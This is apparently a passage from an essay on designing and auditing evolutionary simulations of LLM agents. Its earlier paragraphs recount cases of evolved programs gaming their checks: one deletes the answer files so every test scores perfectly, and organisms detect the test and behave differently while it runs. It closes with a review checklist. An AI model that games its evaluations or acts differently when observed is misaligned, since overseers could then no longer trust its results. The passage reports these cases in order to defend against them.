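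*Polyworld Movies* describes a leak of this kind that Larry Yaeger found in Polyworld. At first, the program supplied each newborn's energy, and parents gave up none of their own. For a while, the only populations Yaeger got were "indolent cannibals", which stayed in one place, mated, killed each other and ate the dead. After he made parents give part of their own energy to their offspring, these unchanging colonies disappeared, though loose clusters still formed. Energy may not have been the only reason agents gathered, because colonies also appeared in tests where the dead left no food, and staying together made it easy to find mates. An observer who saw only the runs before the change could have concluded that evolution leads to cannibalism. In the Hayek machine, Baum and Durdanovic likewise saw agents exploit any way of creating money.

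Lehman and colleagues collected 32 accounts like this from researchers who had worked with digital evolution since the 1990s. In several, creatures gained resources from nowhere. Karl Sims's swimming creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very fast, which made errors in the simulated physics add up and push them through the water. In later work on soft robots, the program calculated movement in larger time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Tiny creatures evolved with lowest cells that sank into the ground between steps, and the program's correction threw them forward. An energy audit could have caught both problems.

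An audit would miss other exploits. In an experiment with GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, one program deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the test then gave every program a perfect score. If agents can access files, the ledger should therefore be stored, and the reproduction script run, where the agents' tools cannot reach them.

In Avida, Charles Ofria wanted to stop organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so the system tested each mutant in isolation and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. Organisms evolved that recognised the test by its fixed inputs and stopped copying themselves during it. After Ofria randomised the inputs, organisms evolved that performed their speed-raising tasks only part of the time, so some passed the test. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each family line in the real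 environment.

Lehman and colleagues chose these accounts from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection shows that exploits occur in many kinds of system but not how often they occur. They advise researchers to look for loopholes as an adversary would and to watch the evolved behaviour instead of relying on scores. For LLM agents, this means reading a sample of transcripts from every run, especially from the families that grew fastest.

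### Is the choice of settings itself a bias?

A critic could object that a map only moves the bias from the choice of one setting to the choice of a range. In this section's table, six cells favour destroying and three favour contributing, which might suggest that destroying is twice as likely, but the counts depend on which columns are chosen. Seven cells would have favoured contributing and none destroying if the columns had been 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, while all twelve would have favoured destroying with 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.

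The objection is right that the number of cells in which an act wins isn't a probability, because nobody drew the settings at random from the real world. But the map still shows which act spreads at an r of 8 and an *a* of 0.4, and adding or removing columns doesn't change that result. This is a weaker claim than "evolution makes agents cooperative", which a researcher might be tempted to write after a single run. The two markets of Pilgrim and colleagues form a small map of this kind. One market alone would have suggested that competition makes agents careful, and the other that it makes them careless. Together they show that the effect depends on the payment rule.

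The reply doesn't cover settings that stay fixed. Letting attackers keep what they take changes half of the map, and sweeping r and *a* would not reveal this. An experimenter can't vary everything, but can list the fixed rules and use coded agents to test the ones most likely to matter. Applying the map to a real market would also require estimating how much competition in that market takes place among agents that deal with each other.

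### A checklist for someone else's experiment

- **Reproduction:** Find the exact rule, including how it breaks ties. Work out whether an agent gains offspring when its rivals lose resources.
- **Competition:** Estimate *a* from where newborns go and whom they displace, since few papers report it.
- **Actions:** Look for a full list with conditions and effects, like the one in *Why Are We Moral?*. Check whether agents could refuse to help, steal, give and defend themselves.
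- **Founders:** Note which behaviours were present at the start, in what proportions, and whether relatives stayed together.
- **Information:** Check whether agents knew the reproduction rule or saw what others had done.
- **Predictions:** See whether the researchers wrote them down beforehand and tested the program with simple coded agents.
- **Runs:** Count the runs per setting and their length, and ask which settings the researchers tried and dropped. Lehman and colleagues warn that papers usually report only the final, successful experiments.
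- **Ledger:** Add up what entered and left. This is easiest where one account covers everything, as energy does in the world of Hansen and colleagues, and where the researchers publish their records.
- **Controls:** Look for a run with randomly chosen parents and the same rewriting model.
- **Conclusion:** Check that it names the settings. If the paper tested one reproduction rule and one set of actions, its result applies to those.
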